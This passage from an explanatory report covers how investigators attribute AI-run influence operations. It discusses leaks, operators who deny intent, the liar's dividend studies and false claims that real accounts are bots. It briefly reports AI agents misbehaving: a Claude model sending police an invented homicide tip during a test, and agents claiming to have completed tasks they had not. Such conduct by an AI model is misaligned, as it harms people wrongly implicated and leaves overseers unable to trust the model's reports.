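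When an operator runs a downloaded model, the prompts may exist only on machines the operator controls. Investigators then depend on mistakes, informants, police seizures or leaks. Bot Mutiny describes an attacker who targeted South Korean banks and mistakenly left Claude Code session histories in open directories. Similar exposed logs helped Unit 42. A decoy such as Shibboleth can identify the model and harness, but not the person who deployed them.

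Leaks can reveal links between an operator and a government that no detector could. For *Johnny on the spot* (2026), Lyndell obtained the hacked correspondence of John Mark Dougan, a former American sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia, and examined his connections with Russian intelligence and the Storm-1516 campaign. Lyndell's *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (2026) investigates a Russian team that spreads fake content in the name of real news outlets, and links it to Foreign Ministry officials and Security Council staff. Hacked files need independent confirmation, because whoever stole them may have altered them or released only some of them. Banks, hosting companies and sellers of accounts may have records that match the files, whichever model the operator used.

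### "The agent acted on its own"

An operator can admit to running an agent but deny having intended what it did, and sometimes the denial is true. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, during a test, one of its Claude models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". Their complaint was about supervision, and a company can supervise an agent badly without intending harm.

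If an operator denies intending the deception, the best evidence against them is the agents' instructions, the agents' permissions and how the operator responded to what the agents did. If the operator instructed the agents to pose as independent voters, the deception was intentional. Vague instructions make intent harder to prove, since agents can coordinate without being told to, as they did in Orlando and colleagues' simulation. But an operator who reads the results every week and lets the agents continue can hardly claim not to know what they are doing.

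An agent's own account is weak evidence. *Agents of Chaos* describes several cases in which agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. An investigator therefore needs the system's records as well as the agent's explanation.

This denial is of little use in civil cases. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own incorrect advice about a fare, and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm or that they could not have foreseen it. The denial is more useful against a criminal charge that requires intent, because prosecutors must prove what the defendant knew or wanted.

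### Genuine evidence dismissed as AI

The existence of convincing fakes also helps people whose misconduct is real. Chesney and Citron called this the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), which reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real politician's scandal from text or video, and some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation.

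A politician's false denial of a scandal won more support than silence or an apology when the scandal was reported in text, but it was largely ineffective against video. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports one experiment in which 44% of people who had read about the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read the false denial.

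Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find a benefit to calling real video fake. They showed 182 people in a German sample genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring through a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 after the lie, and 3.0 each after the apology. The lie also made participants more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

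The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Grohmann and colleagues compared lying with apologizing, which confirms the misconduct, so they could not separate the benefit of lying from the harm of confessing. Schiff and colleagues compared lies about video with no response at all. Also, only about a sixth of the lie's effect on the leadership ratings came through the belief that the video was fake. The German participants knew little about the politicians beforehand, so they may have been easier to mislead than the politicians' own voters. Neither study found that the lie itself reduced general trust in the media.

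The result for text matters most for simulated personas, because chat logs, leaked emails and internal reports are the kind of evidence that exposes operators. A model could forge any of them, so an operator can claim that a genuine leak is AI-generated. That claim is much less believable if a message's recipient also has a copy, or if a bank has a record of the payment it mentions.

### Real people called bots

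Others can use the same uncertainty to dismiss people they disagree with. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examines posts on X that followed Ukrainian drone strikes on three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex in October 2026. The posts claimed that accounts in communities around the German party AfD, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK had gone quiet because people in Russia ran them. Six of the most widely shared posts together drew 6.3 million views.

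The chart that these posts cited most often showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak. Most of this traffic comes from the software that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, so the chart contained no information about social media accounts. Graphika instead counted posts in AfD-related communities. The total fell 4% in a week, from 42,040 posts by 1,037 accounts on Sunday 4 October to 40,365 posts by 1,022 accounts on Sunday 11 October. The Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38% over the previous 11 weeks. None of the communities named in the claims lost its active accounts or heaviest posters.

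These figures refute the claim that the communities fell silent. They do not prove that every account in those communities is genuine, because a Russian operator could use servers outside Yandex. But the accusation had already spread beyond X. A Czech member of the European Parliament had shared a chart of a supposed collapse in activity around the AfD, and the French newspaper Le Parisien had repeated his claim.

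A person accused of being a bot has few good ways to respond. Text detectors sometimes flag human writing, a fluent reply may increase suspicion, and proving one's identity in public means giving up anonymity. The platform could privately check the account's login history and connections, but the strangers making the accusation usually can't see those records.
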